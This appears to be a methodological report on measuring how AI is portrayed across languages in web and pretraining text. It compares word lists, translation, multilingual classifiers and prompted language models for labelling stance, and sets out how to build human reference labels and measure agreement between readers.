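Coverage of AI rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On the 18 sites that Ryazanov and colleagues searched, the number of articles mentioning AI rose from an average of 132 a month in the six months before the release to 842 a month in the six months after. That is a 6.4-fold increase, although the paper's abstract describes it as tenfold. Google may favour recent articles, which would exaggerate the rise. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) found that headlines about ChatGPT and AI rose from 748 in December 2022 to 2,716 in February 2023.

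The 18 sites are all in English, so they don't show whether coverage grew as fast in other languages. In an older study of Austria, reported by Ryazanov and colleagues, Brantner and Saurwein found that about 40% of mentions of AI between 1991 and 2018 came from 2018 alone. Coverage was therefore already rising steeply in at least one German-speaking country before ChatGPT.

A training corpus that pools many years of web text will contain much less about AI than a recent snapshot. For example, 3.3 of the 7.2 petabytes of raw web data behind HPLT 3.0 came from Internet Archive crawls made between 2012 and 2020, so nearly half of the data predates ChatGPT.

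Dates can also create a false difference between languages. Suppose that in two languages 0.3% of documents written before ChatGPT and 1.8% of those written afterwards are about AI. If 90% of the first language's corpus is from before the release, its overall AI share is

0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 1.8% = 0.45%.

If only half of the second language's corpus is that old, its share is

0.5 × 0.3% + 0.5 × 1.8% = 1.05%.

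The second language appears to devote more than twice as much of its text to AI, although the two languages devoted equal shares to it in each period. Using the same snapshots for every language reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a page in a 2026 snapshot may date from 2015. Grouping pages by publication date is better where dates are available, as they are for most news articles.

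The monthly number of articles in the news archive *Infini-News* peaked at 18.1 million in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and fell noticeably from mid-2023, when many publishers began blocking web crawlers. A raw count of AI articles would therefore understate growth after that point. Dividing by the total number of articles from the same month corrects for the smaller archive, but not for changes in which publishers it includes. For example, if newspapers that cover AI heavily were more likely to block crawlers in Germany than in Turkey, German coverage would appear to grow more slowly. Repeating the comparison with only the websites present in every year would show how much of the trend comes from these changes.

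## Classifying stance toward AI across languages

After finding documents about AI, researchers label each one's stance toward it. They can match the document's words against a translated sentiment list, translate it into English and classify the translation, run a multilingual classifier on the original, or prompt a large language model to classify it. All four methods make errors, and if those errors skew positive in one language and negative in another, the two languages can appear to portray AI differently when they don't.

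For many languages, probably no one has published a measure of how large those errors are. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks (standard tests for language models) and found that 36% of the 219 languages covered appear in only one benchmark. Low-resource languages, which have little digital text, had tests for one to three kinds of task, compared with 14 for high-resource languages.

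### Labels for stance and behaviour

The usual definition of stance, as given in *SemEval-2026 Task 3* (2026), the description of a competition in sentiment and stance analysis, has a single "neither" option. That is too broad for text about AI, because it covers both an essay that weighs hopes against fears and a sales report with no opinion in it. A more usable scheme has four fields:

- *Target:* one fixed proposition, such as "AI does more good than harm".
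- *Writer's stance:* favourable, unfavourable, mixed or none.
- *Quoted stance:* the same four options, for the people quoted in the text.
- *AI behaviour:* acts as intended, acts against its developers' or users' intentions, fails by mistake, more than one of these, or none.

The behaviour field records the feature that the alignment pretraining experiment varied. The table applies the scheme to some invented hard cases.

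| Case | Text | Writer's stance | Quoted stance | AI behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted criticism | A reporter writes that, according to a nurses' union, the hospital's AI "keeps missing fractures". | none | unfavourable | fails by mistake |
| Irony | "Brilliant. The chatbot has booked Dad into a hotel in the wrong Sydney." | unfavourable | none | fails by mistake |
| Advertising | "Our AI assistant answers your email while you sleep." | favourable | none | acts as intended |
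| Fiction | In a novel, a ship's computer lies to the crew and locks them out. | none | none | acts against intentions |
| Two-sided essay | "Let AI read X-rays, but never let it choose whom to bomb." | mixed | none | none |

Ironic complaints usually use words of praise, so a method that takes them literally will make text look too favourable. *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers* (2026) cites research in which language models' readings of ironic emoji sometimes matched people's and sometimes didn't. The advert counts as favourable even though a company wrote it to sell something, and recording the register lets researchers count adverts separately. The novel gets "none" for stance because a plot isn't an argument, but it would be unfavourable if the novelist warned against building such machines in a preface.

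Many existing tests and prompts have no option for neutral text. *Rationale-Guided Knowledge Distillation for Cross-Lingual Stance Detection* (2026) uses three datasets, on Swiss politics, Catalan independence and vaccination, all labeled only "favor" or "against". The prompt in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) allows only those two answers. A model that follows such a prompt has to assign a stance even to a page of installation instructions for an AI program. If it tends to pick "favor", text in languages with a lot of technical documentation will be classified as more favorable to AI than it is.

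Weeber and colleagues used a five-point prompt whose middle option combines "neutral" with "ambivalent". The prompt also reserves the most positive score for texts that mention nothing negative about the subject, so an enthusiastic article would lose a point for quoting one critic. The scale therefore measures how one-sided a text is, which isn't quite the same as the writer's stance.

### Translated word lists

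The method that needs the least computing power starts with a list of English words labeled as positive, negative, or associated with particular emotions. A translator converts the list into each language, and a program counts the matches in each document. The program can process millions of documents on an ordinary computer.

In *Cross-lingual Opinions and Emotions Mining in Comparable Documents*, Saad, Langlois and Smaïli (2025) manually translated a list of 1,551 English emotion words into 3,207 Arabic words. They then reduced the words in each text to simpler forms so that more would match the list, and checked the resulting labels against one reader's labels for 100 news sentences. Accuracy ranged from 85% for joy to 100% for surprise.

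These results look better than they are because most sentences express none of the rarer emotions. The published scores for disgust imply that the reader found it in only eight sentences and that the list missed two of them, yet accuracy was still 98%. The scores also measure how well the list detects emotions, not stance.

When word lists are used to classify stance, the most common error is probably mistaking an unpleasant subject for an unfavourable view. "The AI spots cancer early enough to prevent most deaths" is good news about AI, but a list would count "cancer" and "deaths" as negative. Lists therefore tend to make text about medicine or security look too negative. They also miss words whose endings they don't cover, and a document with no matches looks neutral. Finnish text could therefore seem more neutral than English text simply because fewer Finnish words match the list.

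Saad and colleagues also report a 2009 study in which Brooke and colleagues compared translated English sentiment resources with Spanish ones built from scratch. Translation hurt performance, and Brooke's team concluded that building new resources was worth the effort.

A separate experiment by Saad and colleagues shows a useful way to check any of the four methods. They used one classifier for English and one for Arabic to label text as subjective or objective. The two classifiers agreed almost perfectly on sentences that were translations of each other, less on matching articles from the English and Arabic editions of Euronews, and least on 305 pairs of BBC and Al Jazeera articles about the same stories. Since the classifiers agreed when the content was identical, their disagreement on the BBC and Al Jazeera articles probably reflects a real difference in how the two outlets wrote.

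Such agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct. The Arabic classifier was trained on labels that the English one assigned to translated text, so it probably reproduced many of the English classifier's mistakes. Their accuracy on news was only about 72%.

### Translating the documents first

In the translate-then-classify approach, a translation system converts every document into English and an English classifier labels the result. Researchers need only one classifier and one set of training labels, and an English speaker can read the translation of any document that gets a surprising label. Translation is the main cost, since a sample of 100,000 documents at about 1,200 tokens each has about 120 million tokens to translate.

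One large corpus, FineWeb2, has already been machine-translated into English. Penedo, Kydlíček and two colleagues released the translation in 2026 as FineTranslations. Johnson, Ash and colleagues used it to compare languages in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026). Their main study measured how story-like English web text is, using features such as conflict, emotion and how firmly a passage is set in a particular place. They labelled 400 passages by hand, had a large language model label 25,000 more, and trained two small classifiers on the model's labels. The classifiers then scored about 13 million passages.

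Johnson and colleagues tested these classifiers against human labels they had held back. Agreement averaged 0.68 for nine of the features (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), close to the 0.71 that three large language models averaged on a different set of passages. A study of AI could build a stance classifier the same way.

To compare languages, Johnson and colleagues took 10,000 documents each in English, Arabic, German and French. They cut the documents into three-sentence passages, kept up to three per document, and ran the classifiers on English text, using translations for the other three languages. German and French scored close to English on all features, but Arabic scored higher on being set in a particular place.

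The Arabic result has at least three possible explanations. The Arabic documents might include more local news, the translation system might spell out places that an Arabic writer left implicit, or the classifier might respond to some quirk of translated English. Johnson and colleagues, who present the experiment as a first look, didn't score any of the originals, so they can't separate these explanations. The same three explanations would be possible if Arabic text about AI scored as unusually hostile by this method.

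Translation might also flatten tone, turning a furious sentence into a merely critical one or a joke into a statement of fact. If 40% of a language's documents about AI were favourable and 20% unfavourable, and translation made a tenth of each group look neutral, the measured shares would be 36% and 18%. English documents aren't translated, so every other language would look slightly more neutral by comparison. The error would be worse if translation mainly lost irony, because ironic complaints would then count as praise.

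Older studies disagree about how much sentiment survives translation. Saad and colleagues describe a 2008 study in which Bautin and colleagues translated news from eight languages into English and measured the sentiment attached to people and places. They concluded that the translations had serious errors but kept enough sentiment to be useful. In 2016, Araujo and colleagues found that translating text and using English methods was competitive with using methods built for each language. Hajmohammadi and colleagues were more doubtful in 2015, because languages differ in how often they use particular words to express feelings. Translation systems have improved greatly since then, so these studies are weak evidence about how much translation flattens sentiment today.

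*Zero-shot narrative detection in social messaging* (2026) has a more recent design that suits this problem. It tested how well language models recognised which known storyline a text was spreading, first in Bulgarian, Portuguese, Hindi and Russian documents and then in English translations of them. The same kinds of prompt worked best on both versions, which is mildly reassuring, but a storyline is easier to preserve in translation than sarcasm.

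A direct test for flattening could have native speakers label a few hundred original documents about AI while English speakers label the translations without seeing the originals. If the English speakers chose "none" more often, translation would be the likely cause. A third group labelling documents originally written in English would show whether English speakers choose "none" more readily in general.

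### A multilingual classifier

A multilingual classifier starts as a language model pretrained on text in many languages. Researchers then train it further on labelled examples, often all in English, and run it on documents in other languages. This can work because the pretrained model represents similar sentences in similar ways whatever their language. Someone has to label a few thousand examples, but after that each document takes very little compute to process.

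*X-Stance* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2020) was one of the first large tests of whether stance detection transfers between languages. Its data come from a Swiss website that asks election candidates political questions, such as whether Switzerland should seek a free trade agreement with the United States. Candidates choose an answer from "yes" to "no" and can add a comment. Vamvas and Sennrich used each answer as the stance label for its comment, which gave them 67,000 labelled comments without paying annotators.

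Multilingual BERT, a model pretrained on 104 languages, was trained on the German and French comments, each paired with its question. Italian comments appeared only in the test. The table gives F1 averaged over "favor" and "against".

| Method | German | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 60.8 | 65.1 | 59.3 |
| fastText word-based classifier | 69.9 | 71.2 | 53.7 |
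| Multilingual BERT | 76.8 | 76.6 | 70.2 |

Multilingual BERT's score fell about 6.5 points in Italian but was still 11 points above the simple guess. The word-based classifier scored below the guess because few of the German and French words it had learned appear in Italian. When Vamvas and Sennrich trained and tested a version with every question in English, the Italian score rose to 71.7.

A new topic was about as hard for the classifier as a new language. It scored 69.9 on German and French comments about healthcare and the political system, two topics left out of training. Vamvas and Sennrich had too few Italian comments on new questions to test a new topic and a new language together. A classifier trained on English comments about politics would face both difficulties if it had to label Korean text about AI.

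The experiment also shows why the classifier needs to know the target. Some candidates pasted the same comment under several questions. One such comment, which called for open borders for goods and responsible citizens, counted as in favour of trade talks with the United States and against leaving the Schengen Agreement. When Vamvas and Sennrich removed the questions, the score fell by about three points in all three languages.

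Some of the model's apparent errors were reasonable readings of the text. One candidate supported free opening hours for shops but commented, "Except Sunday. That should remain a day of rest." The model labeled this comment "against", as many people would if they saw only the comment. A web page about AI doesn't come with its author's answer to a yes-or-no question, so a measure of portrayal has to rely on what a reader could infer from the text.

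X-Stance can't show how well English labels transfer to other languages, because its training comments were in German and French. It tested transfer to Italian, which shares an alphabet, a country and a political system with the two training languages. English and Thai differ much more.

The usual error is to detect less in the languages without labels, which shrinks differences or even reverses them. Imagine that 20% of English documents about AI are unfavourable and 40% of Korean ones are. The classifier flags 80% of the unfavourable documents in English but only 60% in Korean, and in both languages it wrongly flags 10% of the others. The measured figures are

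English: 0.8 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 24%

Korean: 0.6 × 40% + 0.1 × 60% = 30%.

The gap shrinks from 20 points to 6. If the classifier found only 40% of the unfavourable Korean documents, it would label 22% of all Korean documents unfavourable, and Korean text would look slightly less hostile to AI than English text.

The mix of labels in the training data also affects the results. Among the datasets listed in *Few-Shot Cross-Lingual Stance Detection with Sentiment-Based Pre-Training* (2021), 69% of French tweets about Emmanuel Macron and Marine Le Pen are labelled "against", compared with 47% of the French comments in X-Stance. A classifier trained on the tweets would tend to label ambiguous text "against". Since more text is ambiguous to a classifier in unfamiliar languages, text in those languages would seem more unfavourable to AI than it is.

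### Prompting a language model

The fourth method is to give a large language model the label definitions, perhaps some worked examples, and the document. It needs no training, and one prompt can cover the writer's stance, the quoted stance and the AI behaviour. Labelling a document this way costs much more than using a small classifier, and long instructions or examples add to the cost of each document.

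A multilingual study also has to decide whether to write the instructions in English or in the language of the document. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, Brack and colleagues, 2025) has the most extensive evidence for English instructions. Its method, JQL, selects educational text for pretraining. Fifteen people scored 511 English web documents for educational value from 0 to 5, with three people reading each one. Ali and colleagues then machine-translated the documents into 35 European languages and asked language models to score the translations, using English instructions and requiring English answers.

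Ali and colleagues compared the models' rankings with the human ones using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical. Most models did about equally well in every language, including low-resource ones. The exceptions were Llama-3.1-8B, which varied between languages, and the even smaller Llama-3.2-3B, which did much worse than the rest. They conclude that models can judge documents in low-resource languages when the instructions are in English.

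This is encouraging but indirect evidence for judging stance. All the test documents were translated from English, so the experiment didn't test the models on text that Latvian or Maltese writers produced for their own readers. Educational value is also less easily lost than stance. An explanation of photosynthesis remains educational in an awkward translation, but a column's stance can depend on whether the reader notices that one sentence is a joke.

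The scores also serve different purposes. JQL ranks documents within a language so that a developer can keep the best ones, and that ranking doesn't change if a model scores every Latvian document one point too low. A study of portrayal counts how many documents fall above or below a threshold, so the same shift could make a mildly favourable Latvian web look neutral while leaving the correlation at 1. In Ali and colleagues' results, Gemma-3-27B ranked documents best but was relatively poor at putting them in the right category.

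The evidence on native-language instructions is mixed. *How and Where to Translate?* (2025) tested prompts partly or fully in Hindi and French on identifying what a user wants. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo got worse when any part of the prompt was in the user's language, but models based on BLOOMZ, a multilingual family, mostly improved. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well models detect stigma toward mental illness in matched English and Chinese versions of chatbot conversations. GPT-4o was right 73.7% of the time in English and 71.7% in Chinese. Its precision didn't differ significantly, so the lower accuracy in Chinese probably came from missing more stigma rather than from more false positives. If classifying stance toward AI worked the same way, Chinese instructions would make text look slightly milder than it is.

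English instructions are therefore the sensible default, but translated instructions are worth testing in each language. *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP* (2025) describes a good design for this. The documents, such as Russian and Ukrainian Telegram posts, stayed in their original languages, and only the language of the prompt varied. Professional translators produced the versions of the prompt and native speakers checked that they meant the same thing, so any change in the labels comes from the language of the instructions.

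### The methods compared in five languages

Becker, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DimStance*, compared small multilingual classifiers with large language models on text in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Nigerian Pidgin. The texts concern politics or the environment. Five native speakers rated the attitude toward each target on two scales from 1 to 9. Valence runs from negative to positive and arousal from calm to excited, so a furious complaint and a quiet objection have similar valence but different arousal. Becker and colleagues averaged the five ratings and measured each system's error as

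√( Σ [(V_p − V_g)² + (A_p − A_g)²] / N ),

where V and A are valence and arousal, *p* marks the system's prediction, *g* marks the human average, and N is the number of targets rated. Lower is better.

The table shows four of the ten systems. Becker and colleagues trained XLM-R, a small multilingual classifier, separately on each language's labels. They prompted two large models, GPT-5 mini and Kimi K2, with 16 examples, and trained a third, Llama-3.3-70B, further on the labels. The last column shows the approximate error from giving every text its language's average rating, calculated from the full dataset's means and standard deviations.

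| Language | XLM-R | GPT-5 mini, prompted | Kimi K2, prompted | Llama-3.3-70B, trained | Always the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.01 | 1.82 | 1.64 | 1.47 | 2.4 |
| German | 1.67 | 1.75 | 1.67 | 1.42 | 2.3 |
| Chinese | 0.75 | 1.49 | 1.04 | 0.68 | 1.1 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 1.73 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 1.16 | 2.6 |
| Swahili | 2.05 | 2.32 | 2.24 | 1.86 | 2.9 |

The large model with further training was best in every language. The prompted models did better than XLM-R in English and Pidgin but worse in Chinese and Swahili, and XLM-R and Kimi K2 were nearly tied in German. Newer models have since replaced the prompted ones and may do better.

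Chinese appears to be the easiest language only because the annotators rated nearly all the Chinese texts near the middle of the scale. Guessing the average rating every time, without reading the text, would give an error of about 1.1, which is lower than GPT-5 mini's. Becker and colleagues found that prompted models produce coarse, grid-like scores, which is a particular problem when the true differences are small. A study that used such a model on Chinese text about AI could report strong opinions where native readers see mild ones.

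Swahili was the hardest language to classify, partly because its annotators disagreed with one another. An individual Swahili annotator's valence rating typically differed from the group's average by almost 3 points, compared with 0.9 for Chinese. No system could closely match reference labels this noisy.

Without examples, the wording of the prompt made a large difference. Becker and colleagues tried three paraphrases of the same instructions on English, and Kimi K2's error ranged from 2.07 to 2.81. Kimi K2 was the worst of three models with one wording and the best with another. These errors are much higher than those in the table, presumably because the prompts contained no examples. Adding examples reduced all three models' errors, but the improvement levelled off at 16 examples for two of them.

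### How often the model changes the conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested whether a modest error rate is tolerable when comparing thousands of documents. They took 37 labelling tasks, including stance detection, from 21 published social science studies and had 18 language models relabel the texts with various prompts, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are further to the right than another's, and compared the conclusions with those from the human labels.

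Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and small models for about half. Missing a real difference was more common than finding a false one. Error rates were highest, approaching 70%, for results close to the threshold for statistical significance. A two-point gap between Spanish and English in the share of text favourable to AI deserves distrust because it could arise by accident much more easily than a thirty-point gap.

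A researcher who wanted a particular result could choose among the models and a few paraphrased prompts to find a statistically significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where none existed. In 68% of cases with a real difference, some combination of model and prompt reversed its direction.

Prompt design explained less than 1% of the variation in risk across the whole experiment, which means only that no style of prompt was reliably safer than another. This is consistent with the earlier figures, because one prompt may still happen to give the wrong answer about Spanish and another about Korean. A researcher who chooses the prompt after seeing the results can exploit this. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried. For a comparison of languages, that could mean running three prompts on each of three models and publishing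 the gap for all nine combinations.

Running more models doesn't help with errors that they all share. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), Wu and Piper asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and people from several cultures to state the morals of stories. On average, a model's answer was more similar to a person's answer than two people's answers were to each other. But the models relied too heavily on widely shared values such as security and benevolence, and too little on rarer or more contested ones such as power and hedonism.

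A model that labels stance could also do well on average by choosing the reading that most people everywhere would accept. It would then miss cases where, for example, Japanese and American readers take a remark about robots differently. Such errors make languages look more alike than they are, and several models could make the same ones. Wu and Piper studied the writing of morals, not the labelling of stance, so it is unknown how much these errors affect measurements of AI's portrayal. Comparing the models' labels with those of native readers would show this.

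### Choosing by language and budget

A prompted model is the most practical choice for a first comparison of large languages such as Spanish, German and Japanese. A random sample of 2,000 AI-related documents per language gives a margin of error of about two percentage points on the share of documents with each stance. This is small compared with the likely labelling errors, so money for a larger sample would be better spent on more prompts, more models and native readers. The prompt should be in English and include about 16 examples, preferably from several languages.

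When the study needs labels for millions of documents, as it would to track small topics or individual websites, a large model can label a sample and a small multilingual classifier can be trained on those labels. JQL shows how little computing this can take. Ali and colleagues trained small scoring models on top of a multilingual embedding model, using 500,000 documents that large models had scored. The result processes about 11,000 documents a minute on one Nvidia A100 chip, so all the German documents in FineWeb2 would take about 27 days. Its rankings were slightly better than those of the large models that scored its training data, though they were noticeably weaker in Irish, Maltese and Basque. A small classifier may not be as accurate for stance, and it will reproduce any bias in the large model's labels.

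For low-resource languages, native labels matter more than a larger model. In Swahili, Becker and colleagues' small classifier, trained on 1,375 labelled texts, beat all three prompted models. Training a large model on the native labels gave the lowest error, so it is the best choice for a team that has the resources for both. Nigerian Pidgin is an exception because it resembles English enough for prompting to work well without training labels.

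Translate-then-classify is most attractive for a study of FineWeb2, since the translations already exist, or for a team that wants to read the documents but doesn't know the languages. It suits languages with good translation systems, and it works better on straightforward text, such as news reports, than on forum jokes. Even then, researchers should also classify a few hundred originals in each language with a multilingual model for comparison.

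Word lists are hard to recommend for comparing languages. They can still track changes within one language, such as whether words expressing fear became more common near mentions of AI after November 2022, because the list omits the same words every year, even if the vocabulary of the text changes.

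## Checking stance labels with human readers in each language

Suppose a study tests its stance classifier on 1,000 documents, 900 in English and 100 in another language, and 92% of the labels are correct. The classifier could still report a gap in stance between the two languages that doesn't exist. To check for this, researchers need reference labels from qualified human readers in both languages.

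### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

A classifier can miss unfavourable documents or wrongly flag others, and each kind of error has its own measure. Sensitivity is the share of unfavourable documents that the classifier labels unfavourable (the same thing as recall, applied to a label instead of a search). Specificity is the share of all other documents that it correctly labels as something else. In this example, 30% of the documents about AI are unfavourable in both languages, but the classifier works much better in English:

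| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unfavourable | 30% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 81% |
| Reported as unfavourable | 30.5% | 25% |

The reported share combines the unfavourable documents that the classifier catches with the others that it wrongly flags:

English: 0.90 × 30% + 0.05 × 70% = 30.5%

Other language: 0.60 × 30% + 0.10 × 70% = 25%.

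The languages appear to be 5.5 points apart. The overall accuracy of 92% hides this because nine-tenths of the test documents are in English.

Reporting accuracy for each language isn't enough, because a classifier can be equally accurate in two languages and still show a false difference between them. Suppose 30% of documents in each language are unfavourable to AI, and the classifier is 90% accurate in both. If all its errors in the first language are missed unfavourable documents and all its errors in the second are false alarms, it would label 20% of documents unfavourable in the first and 40% in the second.

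Classifiers can err in opposite directions. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, tested models on detecting sexism in Arabic YouTube comments. GPT-5.6 Terra and smaller classifiers trained for the task had fairly similar F1 scores, but GPT flagged too many comments as sexist, including religious advice on modesty, while the smaller ones missed implicit sexism.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) measured how far such errors can shift a comparison. It compared how often six models made unsupported claims about things that don't exist, such as an invented film, after different follow-up prompts. The automatic scorer had an overall F1 of 0.916, but for one pair of prompts it gave a difference of 9.3 points, compared with 2.3 from the reference labels. The study compared prompts rather than languages, and its reference labels came from another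 language model, so the result doesn't show how large the problem is between languages.

If researchers know the sensitivity and specificity, they can undo the distortion. The calculation above has the form

reported share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share).

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

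For the example,

English: (0.305 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.255 / 0.85 = 30%

Other language: (0.25 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.50 = 30%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. The denominator measures how well the classifier separates the two groups. If it is zero, the classifier flags unfavourable documents and others at the same rate, and no correction can help. Even when error rates are equal in both languages, the measured gap between them is the real gap multiplied by the denominator, so with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.9, a real gap of 20 points would be measured as 16.

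The error rates have to come from the language in question. Applying the English rates to the other language would give (0.25 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 23.5% and widen the false gap to 6.5 points.

### Making the reference labels

Some published checks cover only English. *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026) describes a stance check that used 150 items and two native English-speaking annotators. The annotators agreed reasonably well with each other and with the model, but a check like this can't establish error rates in other languages.

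Conrad, Rezkellah and colleagues (2026) describe a fuller procedure in *Swiss4Arg*. They recruited three native speakers per language to mark the parts of each argument in Swiss voting brochures, which the government publishes in German, French, Italian and Romansh. The guidelines were in English, with examples in each language. All twelve readers attended a one-hour workshop and labelled a trial batch, and the researchers gave each reader written feedback on that batch before the main work began.

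Holding the workshop in English kept the instructions consistent but limited recruitment to people who know English. Those people may have read more American coverage of AI, which could affect their labels. Translating the guidelines avoids this restriction. To check the translation, a second translator can put it back into English without seeing the original, which would reveal, for example, that "unfavourable" had become "hostile" in Polish.

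The guidelines for each language should include examples from that language, not only translations. Bazaid and Zubiaga wrote separate guidelines for Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, with the same structure but examples from each dialect. Similarly, a guideline on irony about chatbots needs jokes that local writers would make.

Choosing the readers also takes care. In their first pilot, Bazaid and Zubiaga selected participants only by where they lived. Some participants, including one of a different nationality, gave labels that differed markedly from the rest. Bazaid and Zubiaga then required nationality, country of birth and current residence to match. A study of Spanish might instead recruit from several countries and record where each reader comes from.

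At least two people should label each document independently, without seeing the classifier's answer. Someone then has to settle their disagreements, which is called adjudication. Because the content was the same in all four languages, Conrad and colleagues took a majority vote of all twelve readers, and an adjudicator broke the ties. Stance needs a separate decision in each language, because a joint vote would hide any real difference in what the versions convey.

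The set should also include perhaps a hundred parallel documents, which exist in every language of the study. Ideally, each language would be the original for some of them, so that they aren't all translated from English. Mixing them with the ordinary documents keeps readers from treating them differently.

### Measuring agreement between readers

Two people who label at random will sometimes agree, so researchers usually report a coefficient that allows for chance. For two readers, Cohen's kappa is

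κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the share of documents on which they agree and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two Korean readers, A and B, label 100 documents about AI:

| | B: unfavourable | B: other |
|---|---|---|
| A: unfavourable | 20 | 10 |
| A: other | 10 | 60 |

The two readers agree on 80 of the 100 documents. Each labels 30% as unfavourable, so by chance they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, but it can handle more than two readers and missing labels. Here it is 0.53, below the 0.67 that Conrad and colleagues describe as a commonly accepted threshold.

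Kappa can be very low when almost every document has the same label. If two readers each marked five of 100 documents as unfavourable but never the same ones, they would agree on 90% of the documents and kappa would be −0.05. In *I play of the cello* (2026), readers of one set of Japanese sentence pairs showed high agreement but a kappa of zero, because every pair had the same expected answer. A language with little criticism of AI could get a low kappa for the same reason. Reporting raw agreement and the share of each label alongside kappa makes this visible.

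### How much agreement varies by language

I know of no better guide to what a study of AI would face than datasets on other subjects.

*GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides labels for stance toward gender in YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria. *AfriSenti* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2023) provides sentiment labels for tweets in 14 African languages, and *AfriHate* (2025) covers hate speech in 15. The table also includes the Swiss brochures.

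| What readers labelled | Coefficient | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance toward gender | alpha | India, 0.83 | Nigeria, 0.49 |
| Parts of arguments | alpha | German, 0.685 | Italian, 0.463 |
| Sentiment of tweets | free-marginal kappa | Hausa, 0.66 | Oromo, 0.20 |
| Hate speech | free-marginal kappa | 0.81 | 0.46 |

Free-marginal kappa assumes chance agreement depends only on the number of labels, so the last two rows aren't comparable with the first two. Differences within a row can also come from the choice of texts. *AfriHate* reports its highest agreement for Kinyarwanda and Twi, possibly because the researchers collected only tweets that already looked abusive.

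The low figure for Oromo has a more practical explanation. Muhammad and colleagues had trouble finding annotators for Oromo and Tigrinya, and unreliable internet and limited access to computers made the work harder. They trained the Oromo annotators but still found severe problems in the labels. Conrad and colleagues also struggled to recruit qualified readers for Romansh, which has about 38,000 speakers.

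Some texts are hard for anyone to label. Muhammad and colleagues give an Igbo sentence that can mean "sometimes you act with great maturity" or, as a sarcastic question, "will you ever be able to talk sensibly?" A listener could tell the two apart by intonation, but on Twitter the only difference may be a question mark that the writer left out.

People who share a language can still read the same text differently. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) asked people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States whether the same 1,580 English posts were hateful. The majority labels of all five countries matched on only 56.2% of posts. Australia and Britain matched on 83.7%, and Singapore and South Africa on 74.0%.

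To check whether the countries disagreed only because individuals vary, the researchers also compared groups of five labels drawn at random from all the countries. These random groups agreed with each other more often than the countries did on average, so individual variation doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Culture may not explain all of the rest, because the researchers recruited through different platforms in Singapore, the United States and the other three countries.

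Dialect can also affect how often annotators agree. *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets* (2024) found that agreement on labels such as "neutral" and "not sarcastic" tended to fall as texts became more dialectal. One explanation it offers is that a reader has to understand the whole text to rule out sarcasm, which is difficult in someone else's dialect. An Egyptian reader may therefore be a poor judge of stance in a Moroccan forum thread about AI.

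### Careless labels and real disagreement

Low agreement can mean that readers were careless or that the text supports more than one reading. Giving readers some documents twice helps to distinguish these causes, because careless readers change their labels more often than readers with a settled view. Including documents with an obvious answer also helps, because careless readers make errors on those too. Asking two readers who disagree to explain their labels may show that one missed a joke or that both readings are sensible.

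In Nigeria, 18.9% of the comments about gender had no majority label for stance, compared with 3.1% in Kenya and 1.0% in India. Koch and colleagues attribute this largely to real ambiguity. For example, "Man must hustle" could be a description, a stereotype or encouragement.

That is probably only part of the explanation. The Nigerian readers also agreed less on the easier question of whether a comment referred to gender, with an alpha of 0.54, compared with 0.80 in India. The same three people read the entire Nigerian sample, which included English, Nigerian Pidgin, Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo, so some of them may not have known all the languages well.

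Researchers should correct careless labels but keep real disagreement in the data, because a majority vote can hide it. Suppose 30% of a language's documents about AI each seem unfavourable to one reader in three, and the rest seem unfavourable to none. The majority vote gives an unfavourable share of 0%, while averaging the readers' labels gives 10%. If all readers in another language agree that 10% of its documents are unfavourable and the rest are not, both methods give 10%, so the two languages match only on the average. Publishing the individual labels lets others calculate both measures.

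### Testing whether the scores mean the same thing

Measurement equivalence means that the same score has the same meaning in every language compared. The DimStance ratings show why it can't be assumed. On a scale from 1 to 9, texts about nuclear energy averaged 6.4 in English and 5.2 in Chinese, while texts about climate change averaged 3.1 in English and 4.1 in Chinese. The Chinese writers may have been milder, or the Chinese readers may have avoided the ends of the scale. Becker and colleagues used different texts for each language, so the averages can't show which explanation is right.

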